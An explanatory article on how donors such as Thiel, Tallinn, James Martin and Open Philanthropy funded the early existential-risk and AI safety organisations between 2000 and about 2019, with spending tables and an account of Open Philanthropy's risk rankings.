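# Early philanthropic funding for existential risk and AI safety organisations

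## The organisations, the kinds of grant and the size of the field

Between 2000 and about 2019, a few donors and foundations funded the first organisations that worked on existential risk and AI safety. The sums were small. In 2014, two institutes did almost all the work on AI safety and spent $1.75 million between them, according to Sebastian Farquhar's 2017 count for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways to do the most good per unit of money or time.) *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, lists the investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the key funders up to 2012, and Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy as the key funders in the following decade. Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, and is now called Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, the foundation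 of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funds most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom includes in the second category futures in which people survive but civilisation collapses and never recovers, or in which it reaches its full technical powers and puts them to irreparably bad use. The exact definition remains unsettled, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to and compares several rival definitions.

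A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war, whether or not it threatens extinction. In 2014 Open Philanthropy used the term more narrowly, for risks bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory, which is close to the meaning of existential risk.

AI safety here means technical research and policy work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Much of the early technical work started from the worry that a very capable system would pursue exactly the goal its designers gave it, and that the goal would be subtly wrong. Policy work dealt with questions such as how states might use AI as a weapon, or which rules could be enforced.

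### Why ordinary funders stayed away

Bostrom attributed the lack of money partly to the fact that a lower risk of extinction benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing for it. Even a large country that pays for the work therefore gets only a small part of the benefit, and most of the beneficiaries are not yet born and cannot pay. The research was also awkward for universities because it cut across disciplines and no established method fitted it. When Bostrom searched the Scopus database in August 2012, he found far fewer papers on human extinction than on dung beetles. He also expected that any new money would tend to go to minor risks that could be studied with the methods of an existing discipline.

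Open Philanthropy argued similarly, as a funder, that governments and companies may have too little incentive to address highly uncertain, improbable risks whose consequences everyone would share. This argument is reasonable for governments and companies, but it explains less about the large private foundations, which answer to neither voters nor shareholders and could in principle have funded work on these risks.

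For conventional foundations, the likelier obstacle was that they had nothing familiar to judge. Campos and Schiff, in the handbook chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that the field had no specialised curriculum, university programmes, credentials or record of success, so funders had to back people without the usual signals of credibility. Foundations could not easily turn to mainstream computer scientists for advice either, because they paid the subject limited attention before an open letter of 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's August 2015 report, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The field's origins probably did not help. Beard and Torres (2024) describe the first phase of existential risk studies as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian, meaning that it was committed to the technological transformation of human beings.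 This was an unusual cause for a conventional foundation to support.

These explanations are plausible, but they are mostly arguments about incentives and do not show what any foundation's board thought. Bostrom also ran one of the institutes that needed the money. When the Future of Life Institute offered grants in 2015, it received about 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million in total, which suggests that a lack of willing researchers was not the main constraint.

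### The first organisations

Five organisations formed the core of the early field:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, first meant to build a friendly AI and later did mathematical research on how to make one safe.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford from 2005, studied large questions about humanity's future, existential risk among them.
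- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank that dates from before 2013, worked across many risks and drew on social science and policy expertise.
- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at Cambridge in 2013 to study risks that could lead to human extinction.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group that the MIT professor Max Tegmark led from Boston, began in 2014 with outreach and research and soon gave out grants of its own.

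Tallinn co-founded both CSER and FLI. Open Philanthropy could not report a budget for either in 2015 because both were so new. MIRI raised about $1.24 million in 2014, and FHI operated on about £700,000 (roughly $1 million) in 2013.

### The kinds of grant

General support, also called unrestricted or core funding, is money that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy gave such a grant to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that trains people in clear thinking, and CFAR could spend the money on salaries, rent or a new workshop. A project grant pays only for a stated piece of work. Duke University, for example, had an award from FLI for research on how to build ethics into AI systems, and could not have moved the money to a topic that later looked more promising.

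Regranting means giving money to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients. In 2015 Musk gave FLI $10 million for AI research, and FLI and its reviewers picked the researchers. Good Ventures gave another $1,186,000 through FLI that August, according to its grant record, *Future of Life Institute*. Regranting makes a field's income hard to add up, since the same dollar can appear in the accounts of the donor, the intermediary and the researcher.

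Capacity building is spending meant to increase the number and skill of the people and organisations working on a problem, rather than to produce results on the problem directly. A typical example is a summer school for AI graduate students, for which FLI invited proposals in 2015. Open Philanthropy later ran a programme under this name. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* describes the programme as an effort to get more people working to prevent catastrophes and to help them do it.

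An organisation's runway is how long it can operate on its reserves at its present rate of spending. An organisation with $2 million in the bank and costs of $1 million a year has a runway of two years. Short runways are a bigger problem when several end at the same time. In 2017, Farquhar noticed that the academic grants supporting FLI's researchers and FHI would all run out in 2018, and warned of a possible "funding cliff".

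Room for more funding is the additional money an organisation could use well. It can be small even where the work is important, usually because good staff are hard to find. In 2017 two new university centres, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, had large grants to spend, and Farquhar thought slow hiring might limit their spending. Another million dollars would not have helped a centre much if it was hiring too slowly to spend the grants it already had.

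### What the field spent

Farquhar's series covers 2014 to 2017. AI Impacts, a research project about the future of AI, also published it in 2017 as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. The table below regroups his figures by type of organisation, in millions of dollars. The FHI row includes the Strategic AI Research Centre, an FHI project that received its money through FLI.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
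|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, technical research | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| FHI | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| Company teams (DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain) | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| University technical research | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Other strategy, ethics, outreach and training | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.63 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

MIRI and FHI were the whole field in 2014. Two years later they made up a little under half of it, because companies had begun to employ safety researchers and FLI's awards had reached the universities. MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows at the end of 2016.

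For the other early organisations, the count includes only about $40,000 for GCRI in 2016 and about $80,000 for FLI's own outreach. It has no entry for CSER. The count covers only AI safety, so it excludes what donors spent on pandemics, nuclear war and the study of existential risk in general.

The totals also depend heavily on how Farquhar counted.

Where he could, Farquhar entered money in the year the work took place rather than the year of the award. FLI announced its awards in 2015, and he assumed that researchers spent none of the money that year, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. His entries for FLI-funded projects come to about $1.8 million in 2016, which implies total awards of about $5 million. Counting all of that in 2015 would raise that year's total from $3.28 million to more than $8 million and lower the 2016 total from $6.56 million to under $5 million,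 so the series would show a spike and a drop instead of steady doubling. Farquhar's method is better for measuring how much work was going on, but his figures are not directly comparable with a list of grants by award date. In 2017, for instance, *Timeline of AI safety* records a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI, while Farquhar's forecast for OpenAI's safety team that year is $0.45 million.

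He also included only projects that described themselves as AI safety, or that people in the field described to him that way. This excluded researchers who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, and everyone in near-term AI policy. He also left out a new $27 million centre at the MIT Media Lab because its plans were still vague. If he had included it and spread the money over five years, for example, it would have added more than $5 million a year, over half of the 2017 total.

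A broad definition can make the field look much larger. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports that a Georgetown University study found around 1,800 papers a year at the start of the period 2017 to 2022, using a definition that included ethics, robustness and governance. Dividing $9 million among 1,800 papers would give each one $5,000, so most of them must have had other funding. A narrower definition would lower the total. Critch, in *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI*, used Farquhar's database but called its notion of relevant research "much more liberal" than his own.

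Farquhar also had to estimate how much of the work at organisations with several interests concerned AI. He put FHI at $0.80 million in 2014, which is most of what it had spent the year before, although FHI also studied other risks. If only half of the $0.80 million belonged under AI safety, the 2014 total would be $1.35 million.

Companies did not publish budgets for their safety researchers. Farquhar talked to some of these researchers, guessed how much of their time went to safety, and assumed that each full-time researcher cost about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the $1.6 million for 2016 represents only about five full-time researchers. Raising or lowering the assumed cost by $100,000 changes the 2016 total by about half a million dollars.

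This assumption is a bigger problem for the trend, because several researchers moved from MIRI, FHI and FLI to DeepMind and OpenAI in these years. Farquhar estimates that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his model. Some of the growth is therefore the same people on higher pay. Farquhar acknowledges this and warns that company spending may overstate the growth of the field.

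Farquhar's post gives two totals for 2017. The table adds up to $9.09 million, with CFAR's budget still "tbd", but the heading above the chart gives $10.5 million. For the charts, Farquhar assumed CFAR would spend $1 million, which brings the total only to about $10.1 million. He does not account for the remaining $0.4 million. Both totals are forecasts from February 2017. Farquhar called them "a very loose guess", and he had not checked with the new centres how fast they could grow.

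There are also smaller errors. His entries for 2017 add up to about $1.10 million for ethics and $0.16 million for outreach, and the published table swaps the two figures. He says that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes in 2016, but his data have only 45 lines, several of them for the same university. The figures are not reliable to the second decimal place, although these errors do not change the order of magnitude.

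Later writers have used the lower version. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a later survey, gives about $9 million for 2017 and $111.2 million for 2024. Critch also arrived at about $9 million a year, made up of $5 million for 24 technical projects, with a median budget of $100,000, and $4 million for 20 related projects, with a median of $57,000. Both $9 million figures come from Farquhar's work, so their agreement is not an independent check on it. At Farquhar's rate for company staff, the median technical project could have paid for a third of one researcher.

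## Single patrons and small donors, 2000 to 2013

Before any foundation had a programme for existential risk, a few wealthy people and a larger number of small donors funded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later MIRI. Most of the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) funding came from one man's gift to Oxford University.

### The founding money and the aim of building AI

Brian and Sabine Atkins paid to start the Singularity Institute in July 2000. The size of their gift is unclear. Neither appears in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, which lists donors of $5,000 or more, but the list includes only people who agreed to be named.

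The Atkinses were paying for an attempt to build AI. From 2000 to 2006, the purpose stated on the institute's tax form was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology. When the institute obtained tax-exempt status, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly, by designing and teaching a "seed AI" that could understand and improve itself. The Singularity here means the point at which smarter-than-human minds begin to create still smarter ones. Nova (2004), in the blog post *The Singularity Institute*, copied a line from the institute's website describing it as a non-profit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". One of the institute's first technical projects was Flare, a new programming language for AI, which it launched in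 2001 and cancelled in 2003.

The institute turned to safety gradually. Its mission included the word "Friendly" from the start, and between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In 2007 the institute changed its mission to developing "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AI, and in 2010 it added the aims of fostering a research community and improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. It also kept open the possibility of building an AI itself. In February 2011 its staff told GiveWell (2011) that some of their outreach was groundwork for a future team to build a friendly AI, and the 2013 mission still allowed the organisation to "implement" a smarter-than-human intelligence if necessary. Donors in these years were therefore supporting both safety research and a possible AI developer.

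There was very little money for existential risk or AI safety organisations. *SIAI* (2011), an outside analysis of the Singularity Institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009, puts the institute's balance at the end of 2004 at about $32,450. In its early years the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants. A three-month fundraising drive in 2004 raised $35,000 for a fellowship, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a short online history. That was less than half of Yudkowsky's 2011 salary of about $80,000.

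### Thiel, Tallinn and the other large donors

Peter Thiel first supported the institute by offering to match up to $100,000 in gifts between December 2005 and February 2006. Donors gave the full amount, so the institute raised $200,000. It planned to hire more full-time staff, add a research fellow and organise the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford. Thiel joined its board of advisers six days before the drive closed.

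A larger drive followed in 2007, with a headline figure of $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described Thiel as the drive's backer. He probably did not provide the whole match, because the institute thanked "matching fund donors", in the plural, in an announcement quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007). *SIAI* reports gifts in 2007 of $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Together they gave $323,000, most of the institute's donations that year.

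In December 2010 Thiel invited wealthy people in Silicon Valley to an event for eight unusual non-profits and offered to match each guest's gifts, up to $1,000 per organisation. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* estimates that about 200 people came. The Singularity Institute could therefore have received at most about $200,000 in matching funds from Thiel, if every guest had given it $1,000.

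MIRI puts the Thiel Foundation's total donations to it at $1,627,000. That was a large sum for the institute but a modest one for Thiel, who in September 2006 promised $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation for research on ageing (*Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2006).

Jaan Tallinn, who later created his own grant-making fund, first appears as a major supporter in the winter of 2010–11. He and Edwin Evans, a longer-standing donor, offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts between them. Tallinn's lifetime total in MIRI's list is $1,631,447, almost the same as Thiel's, but the list does not show how much of this he gave before 2014. The total also includes matching money that his gifts brought in from others, so he may have given less himself.

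The list is also a poor guide to the early years because it omits Zahra, who gave almost as much as Thiel in 2007.

### Small donors and how a matching drive worked

MIRI had counted 4,813 contributors over its whole history by April 2026. Many of the early ones found the institute through writing that its staff published free online. Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, a community blog about rationality, in 2009, and the Singularity Institute reported that the site had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month in 2011. In 2010 he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction serial. At least four of the major donors of 2013 first came across the institute through the serial, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

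Matching drives were the usual way to turn these readers into donors. In early 2010, a group of larger donors promised to match other people's gifts dollar for dollar until 28 February, up to $100,000. As the deadline arrived, Khan (2010), in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, passed on the institute's appeal for the last $11,840. Other people had therefore given $88,160, and raising the rest would bring the total, including the match, to $200,000.

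A small donor's gift doubles only if the matching donors would otherwise have kept the unclaimed money. If they would have given the full $100,000 anyway, the small donor's dollar added only one dollar. The terms of the drive do not establish what the matching donors would have done. A match can still be useful if it persuades people to give sooner, or to give at all.

Small gifts had another advantage under American tax law. To remain a public charity, an organisation generally has to show that enough of its income comes from the general public, and very large gifts from one person count only partly towards this. The institute was running short of this public support during the Tallinn–Evans drive, so each small gift gave it more room to accept money from its large donors.

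### The Singularity Institute's income

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to the institute's tax filings, which go back to 2000. ProPublica's online record of the filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, has extracted figures only from 2010 onward. For earlier years, *SIAI* describes donations as growing steadily, with a marked rise from 2006, when the large donors arrived. It reports a surplus in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008.

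The figures below are ProPublica's, in thousands of dollars. Total income includes small amounts of interest and other revenue.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | 756 | 664 | 1,006 | 1,329 |
| Programme income, mainly the Summit | 159 | 282 | 295 | 1 |
| Sale of assets | 0 | 0 | 332 | 366 |
| Total income | 915 | 946 | 1,634 | 1,722 |
| Spending | 645 | 956 | 1,314 | 702 |
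| Net assets at year end | 440 | 430 | 752 | 1,778 |

About a fifth of the institute's income in 2012 and 2013 came from selling assets, so total income overstates how fast donor support was growing. The extracted figures do not identify the assets. In December 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit, along with the institute's old name and web domain, to Singularity University. The timing fits, and the sale also explains why programme income then disappeared.

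At the end of 2011 the institute had enough money for about five months at that year's rate of spending. Two years later it had enough for about two and a half years, partly because it had raised more and partly because it was spending less without the Summit.

In early 2011 staff told GiveWell that total expenses were about $500,000 a year. The 2010 tax filing lists $645,000, but the Summit, which roughly paid for itself, probably accounts for most of the difference. Michael Vassar, the president, earned about $60,000, and the chief operating officer about $50,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month. All fellows received room and board, and some also received $1,500 a month.

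### The Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005 James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. A small part of it reached Bostrom. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, another Oxford philosopher, Julian Savulescu, told Bostrom that Martin intended to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, the university also seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner, though the details are hazy after twenty years. The first grant was enough to employ a few people for three years.

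Anders Sandberg joined in January 2006 as one of the first researchers and later wrote the institute's history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Sandberg (2024) puts the initial grant and its extensions at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, an average of less than £190,000 a year. The total is less than 2 per cent of Martin's gift. The money came through the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift had created.

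The next large sums came from three places:

- The Martin School gave another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, for work on long-range technological change, and a private donor added £225,000.
- Amlin, a reinsurance company, paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for research on risks in the insurance business.
- Private individuals gave £760,000 in total before 2016.

If the Martin School's second grant, the private supplement and the Amlin money are each spread evenly over their years, they come to about £700,000 for 2013, which matches the budget Open Philanthropy later reported. Sandberg divides the income for 2005 to 2016 into 60 per cent from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. These shares add up to 100 per cent, so they exclude public research grants and somewhat overstate the institute's dependence on Martin.

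One of those public grants, from the European Union, shaped FHI's early work. It funded a project on the ethics of human enhancement from 2006 to 2008, and FHI studied how people might improve their mental abilities. Sandberg says the researchers tried to produce what the grant required while protecting time for the questions they cared about more. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they did some of their work mainly for the money. They published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, a large number for such a small group, but Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this may have been research to satisfy grants.

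He also quotes a LessWrong comment about the problem this created. According to the comment, FHI didn't have enough unrestricted money, so it had to chase academic grants, which led it into less important work. Private donors might then see that work and decide not to give.

The Amlin project had a similar drawback. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers' reliance on the same few imperfect catastrophe models could make many insurers fail at once. The question was useful and indirectly related to FHI's interests, but Sandberg calls it "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed the research on.

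AI safety became a main subject at FHI only around 2010, when the work on human enhancement was winding down and the AI chapter of Bostrom's planned book on existential risk was growing into a separate book. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Martin's first grant therefore funded an institute that turned to AI safety several years later, and few donors looking for an AI safety group in 2005 would have chosen a team that mostly studied human enhancement.

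### The two younger organisations

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) grew partly out of FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, helped set it up at Cambridge in 2012 and became its founding executive director. Sandberg gives no figure for its initial funding.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) dates from 2011, and the source and size of its founding money are also unclear.

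### An independent charity and a university institute

The Singularity Institute and FHI were both short of money but worked under different rules, which differed most in hiring. Luke Muehlhauser joined the Singularity Institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director by November. At FHI, appointment panels included academics from outside the institute, and some researchers had to show that they would produce work other academics could understand. This probably kept out some people Bostrom would have liked to hire, but it also provided an outside check that the Singularity Institute lacked.

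The charity's lack of checks let a former contractor steal $118,803 in 2009, more than three times what the 2004 fellowship drive had raised. An intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered the theft, and the institute made her its chief compliance officer within weeks. A university has an established finance office, but its procedures can take a lot of staff time. FHI's administrators joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. Getting one small grant into FHI's account had taken that many emails after both the funder and the university had approved it. Neither case includes an overhead percentage, so it is hard to say which arrangement was cheaper overall.

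FHI had a clear advantage in credibility over the Singularity Institute because it was part of Oxford. The affiliation presumably helped it obtain European and corporate money, although Sandberg observes that FHI at first lacked the prestige and record that academic funders prefer. The Singularity Institute depended on individual donors and its conference, but it also benefited from FHI's academic standing. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote chapters for the Oxford University Press book on the subject that Bostrom co-edited.

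The charity was formally freer than FHI to choose its topics, since it could rewrite its mission, start a blog or drop a programming language without a faculty's approval. But in practice it also spent time on work outside its main purpose, especially the Summit, which was free to attend until 2008 and first made a surplus in 2010. FHI's researchers had no teaching duties, and Ough reports that the pressure to publish in the traditional way fell over time, but in the early years their grants still determined much of what they studied.

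The Singularity Institute ran at least five public fundraising drives between 2004 and early 2011, each for a few hundred thousand dollars at most. FHI had longer grants and needed fewer appeals, but it had to write applications and do research it would not otherwise have chosen. Neither organisation published how many hours it spent on fundraising. FHI's position inside Oxford was also a lasting risk. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and FHI closed in 2024.

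### What the patrons thought they were buying

As co-founders, the Atkinses presumably shared the institute's first aim, a friendly AI that would improve itself. Thiel's reasons are harder to establish. At his event in 2010 he presented the Singularity Institute alongside the Seasteading Institute, the X Prize Foundation and the SENS Foundation, which worked on ageing. These look like ambitious technology projects with long odds, and the selection doesn't suggest that he was mainly funding protection from AI. He may also have been backing particular people, since in 2012 he put $500,000 into MetaMed, a medical research company that Vassar left the institute to co-found. The institute's appeals suited both enthusiasts and worried donors. Its 2007 fundraising announcement, for example, described powerful AI as both an "opportunity" and a "risk".

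Thiel's support did not last. MIRI now lists his foundation among its past contributors, which means it gave less than $500 in the five years before April 2026. The list does not include a reason.

Martin had a broader purpose. He saw the twenty-first century as a "make or break century" with many connected problems. FHI's role within his school was to look out for the long-term problems that other institutes did not cover. The school also expected research to be useful to policymakers. Sandberg says Martin's role "cannot be overstated". Martin took a personal interest in FHI and spoke up for it when he visited Oxford.

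Tallinn gave the clearest safety argument of the four. When he joined the matching drive in 2010, he argued that machines would replace humans as the most intelligent species this century and that people would have only one chance to get the transition right. He examined the institute more closely after he began giving. In May and June 2011 he corresponded about its work with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, and the exchange appeared on GiveWell's mailing list that July.

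## How Open Philanthropy chose which catastrophic risks to fund

Later in 2011, after Karnofsky's exchange with Tallinn, GiveWell started GiveWell Labs, a research programme that could recommend any kind of giving. GiveWell had previously considered only fields it had picked in advance and charities that could use almost any amount of money well, but it dropped both restrictions for Labs. According to Open Philanthropy's *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell planned to spend about a quarter of its research time on Labs, and donors had already promised at least $1 million for its choices.

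Cari Tuna joined GiveWell's board the same year, after a friend put her in touch with Karnofsky, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason*. By 2013 she was working on the investigations, and GiveWell expected Good Ventures to be the first funder to use its recommendations.

### From a list of causes to a programme officer

GiveWell thought that most foundations paid too little attention to their choice of causes. In Open Philanthropy's 2012 post *Strategic Cause Selection*, GiveWell's staff wrote that donors usually pick a field such as education out of personal interest before professionals research the grants within it. They guessed that the choice of field accounted for most of the difference in how much good philanthropists did.

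By 2014 the staff were comparing causes on three criteria. Importance is how much harm a problem could do, or how much good a solution would do. Neglectedness is how little attention others give the problem (at the time, GiveWell scored the opposite, "crowdedness"). Tractability is how much progress additional money could bring.

Open Philanthropy began with shallow investigations, each of which took a fixed amount of time and covered what the problem was, what a funder could do and who was already working on it. Some were very brief. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) relied mainly on conversations with Carl Shulman of FHI and Seth Baum of GCRI, who both worked for organisations that might have benefited if GiveWell had funded the field.

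Promising causes went on to a longer investigation. *Strategic Cause Selection*, Coefficient Giving's current account of its method, describes this stage as a literature review, an outline strategy and sometimes a few exploratory grants. If the cause still looks good, the funder tries to hire someone to lead the work, and stays out of the field if it cannot find the right person.

Open Philanthropy originally planned to commit to between one and three catastrophic risks in 2014, with dedicated staff and $5 million to $30 million a year for each. Karnofsky (2015) reported in *Open Philanthropy Project* that the staff had instead decided to keep a longer list of causes and wait for a strong grant opportunity or job candidate in any of them. Their new goal was to be close, within six months, to at least one "big bet", meaning a grant of $5 million or more, or a full-time hire.

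### Why natural risks ranked low

In 2014, Alexander Berger applied the three criteria to catastrophic risks in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. He thought these risks did well on importance and neglectedness but badly on tractability, because people have little experience of preventing such events and a funder would struggle to know whether it was making a difference.

The importance of natural risks depends heavily on how much weight a donor gives to future generations. Berger estimated that natural catastrophes cause perhaps hundreds or thousands of deaths a year on average, far fewer than common diseases do. The case for working on them is stronger if a catastrophe could permanently change the course of civilisation. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) gives this possibility as a major reason for GiveWell's interest in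 global catastrophic risks as a whole.

Berger also argued more generally that natural risks are small. If humans had faced a 10 per cent chance of extinction every 10,000 years, they would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of surviving for 300,000 years (0.9 to the power of 30). Berger acknowledged a known weakness in this argument, which is that the record may make the past look safer than it was because only a species that has survived can look back at it.

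The evidence on particular risks supported the general argument. An asteroid large enough that it could cause a global catastrophe hits Earth about once in 700,000 years, or a 1 in 7,000 chance per century. NASA had already tracked 93 per cent of asteroids of that size and found none on course for Earth, so the remaining risk was about 1 in 100,000 per century. Volcanic eruptions looked more dangerous, with up to a 1 per cent chance per century of one causing major crop failures. But nobody could prevent an eruption, and scientists had limited ability to predict one.

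### The ratings of March 2015

GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* announced the new priorities in March 2015, with a public summary of how the staff rated each risk. The staff made informal judgements in words rather than calculating a score. The table shows six of the risks, with 1 as the highest priority.

| Risk | Priority | Level of risk | Opportunities for a funder | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
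| Pandemics and biological weapons | 1 | High | Relatively strong | Hire a specialist |
| AI | 2 | High | Highly uncertain | Monitor |
| Geoengineering | 2 | Medium-high | Possibly very strong | Make grants to build up the field |
| Geomagnetic storms | 2 | Medium-low | Relatively strong | Find out if research on power grids would help |
| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Few left | Watch for outstanding opportunities |
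| Nanotechnology | 4 | Medium | Few known | None |

Pandemics came first because natural outbreaks were already a serious threat and new biotechnology could make engineered ones worse. Some preparations would help against both. The field was also complicated, involving national governments, local agencies and companies, and GiveWell thought a specialist would handle it better than its general staff. It saw a risk that work with visible short-term benefits would distract from the long-term purpose.

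**Geoengineering** is deliberate intervention in the climate, and GiveWell was mainly interested in methods that reflect sunlight back into space. Berger thought it should be studied because it might be a cheap and fast emergency measure if climate change turned out worse than expected, and because one small country might be able to afford to try it alone, which could cause a conflict. He found only about $10 million a year of funding for the subject worldwide. Some critics feared that research would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Berger thought this relatively unlikely, and said the aim was better information and rules, whether or not anyone used the technology.

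**Geomagnetic storms** start with eruptions on the sun that throw magnetically charged matter towards Earth, where it can damage power grids. Experts disagreed about the danger. One consultant warned that the worst storm in 200 years could cause a global blackout lasting years, while in another model of a similar storm, about 10 per cent of the US population was at risk of a blackout lasting two weeks to two years. In GiveWell's *Geomagnetic storms*, the economist David Roodman recalls that Howie Lempel, a programme officer, asked him to look into the risk.

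Even a long blackout across a continent would not be a global catastrophe unless it led to something worse, such as war. The staff called this scenario "somewhat conjunctive". Karnofsky explained to a reader that the scenario required more than one fairly specific event to happen together, which made it less likely. For example, three independent events with a 10 per cent chance each have a 0.1 per cent chance of all happening.

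**Nuclear weapons** ranked below geomagnetic storms, which GiveWell considered less dangerous, because nuclear security was less neglected. Berger estimated that foundations were already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on it, and GiveWell found few good opportunities those foundations had missed. Policy work outside the United States had little funding but looked very difficult.

**Nanotechnology** here means building things atom by atom. The most extreme fear was that tiny machines would copy themselves without limit, which the staff thought very unlikely. They had also heard no strong ideas for reducing the risks, though they acknowledged that better ones might appear if the subject got more attention. This is a general problem with rating neglected fields, since a field with no money may have few proposals and so look intractable.

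### What older foundations were funding

Climate change was the only catastrophic risk that received more philanthropic money than nuclear security. Berger estimated that US philanthropy for climate change came to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Besides these two, he knew of no catastrophic risk on which foundations spent $10 million a year.

Biological risks got far less from foundations. The Sloan Foundation had ended its programme on them, and in 2014 the Skoll Global Threats Fund was the only American foundation Berger knew of in the field. Skoll's grants for all its causes came to roughly $10 million in 2011, mostly for climate change. The US government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012.

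GiveWell treated government money differently for different risks, which shows how much its neglectedness ratings depended on judgement. Berger counted NASA's work as a reason to think asteroid detection was crowded, but he saw the much larger government budget for biosecurity as an opportunity, since a foundation might influence how officials spent it. The difference is defensible, because NASA had already found most large asteroids, while many experts told GiveWell that preparations for a pandemic were inadequate.

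### The disagreement over AI

Berger and Karnofsky disagreed about AI in 2014. Berger was inclined to defer to academic AI researchers, most of whom did not seem to regard powerful autonomous systems as a substantial risk. He was interested in the issue mainly because he had not seen a rigorous public assessment that supported their view. He suggested funding one, even if it found little to worry about. He expected AI to get less money than biosecurity or geoengineering.

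Karnofsky thought the stakes justified work on AI even if it had a fairly low chance of success. He was mainly unsure why so little was happening. He guessed that experts had neglected the problem, though they might have had good reasons to think that nobody needed to act yet.

GiveWell began asking computer scientists for their views but paused when it learned that FLI was planning a conference on the subject. Lempel and the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt attended the conference for GiveWell in early 2015. The open letter that followed convinced the staff that a wide range of experts saw real risks and useful research to do. Musk gave $10 million shortly afterwards, so GiveWell became more confident that AI was important and less sure that it was neglected. It decided to coordinate with FLI, and Good Ventures added to FLI's research grants that August.

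### Hits-based giving

In April 2016, Karnofsky set out the general argument for funding long shots in a post that called the approach "hits-based giving". Open Philanthropy was willing to support projects that were more than 90 per cent likely to fail, if the possible benefit was large enough.

His example compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. To find the expected value, a funder multiplies each result by its probability and adds the products. For the risky grant this is 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 500, the same as for the safe one. If success would prevent 10,000 deaths, the risky grant would have twice the expected value of the safe one, although it would still have a 90 per cent chance of failing.

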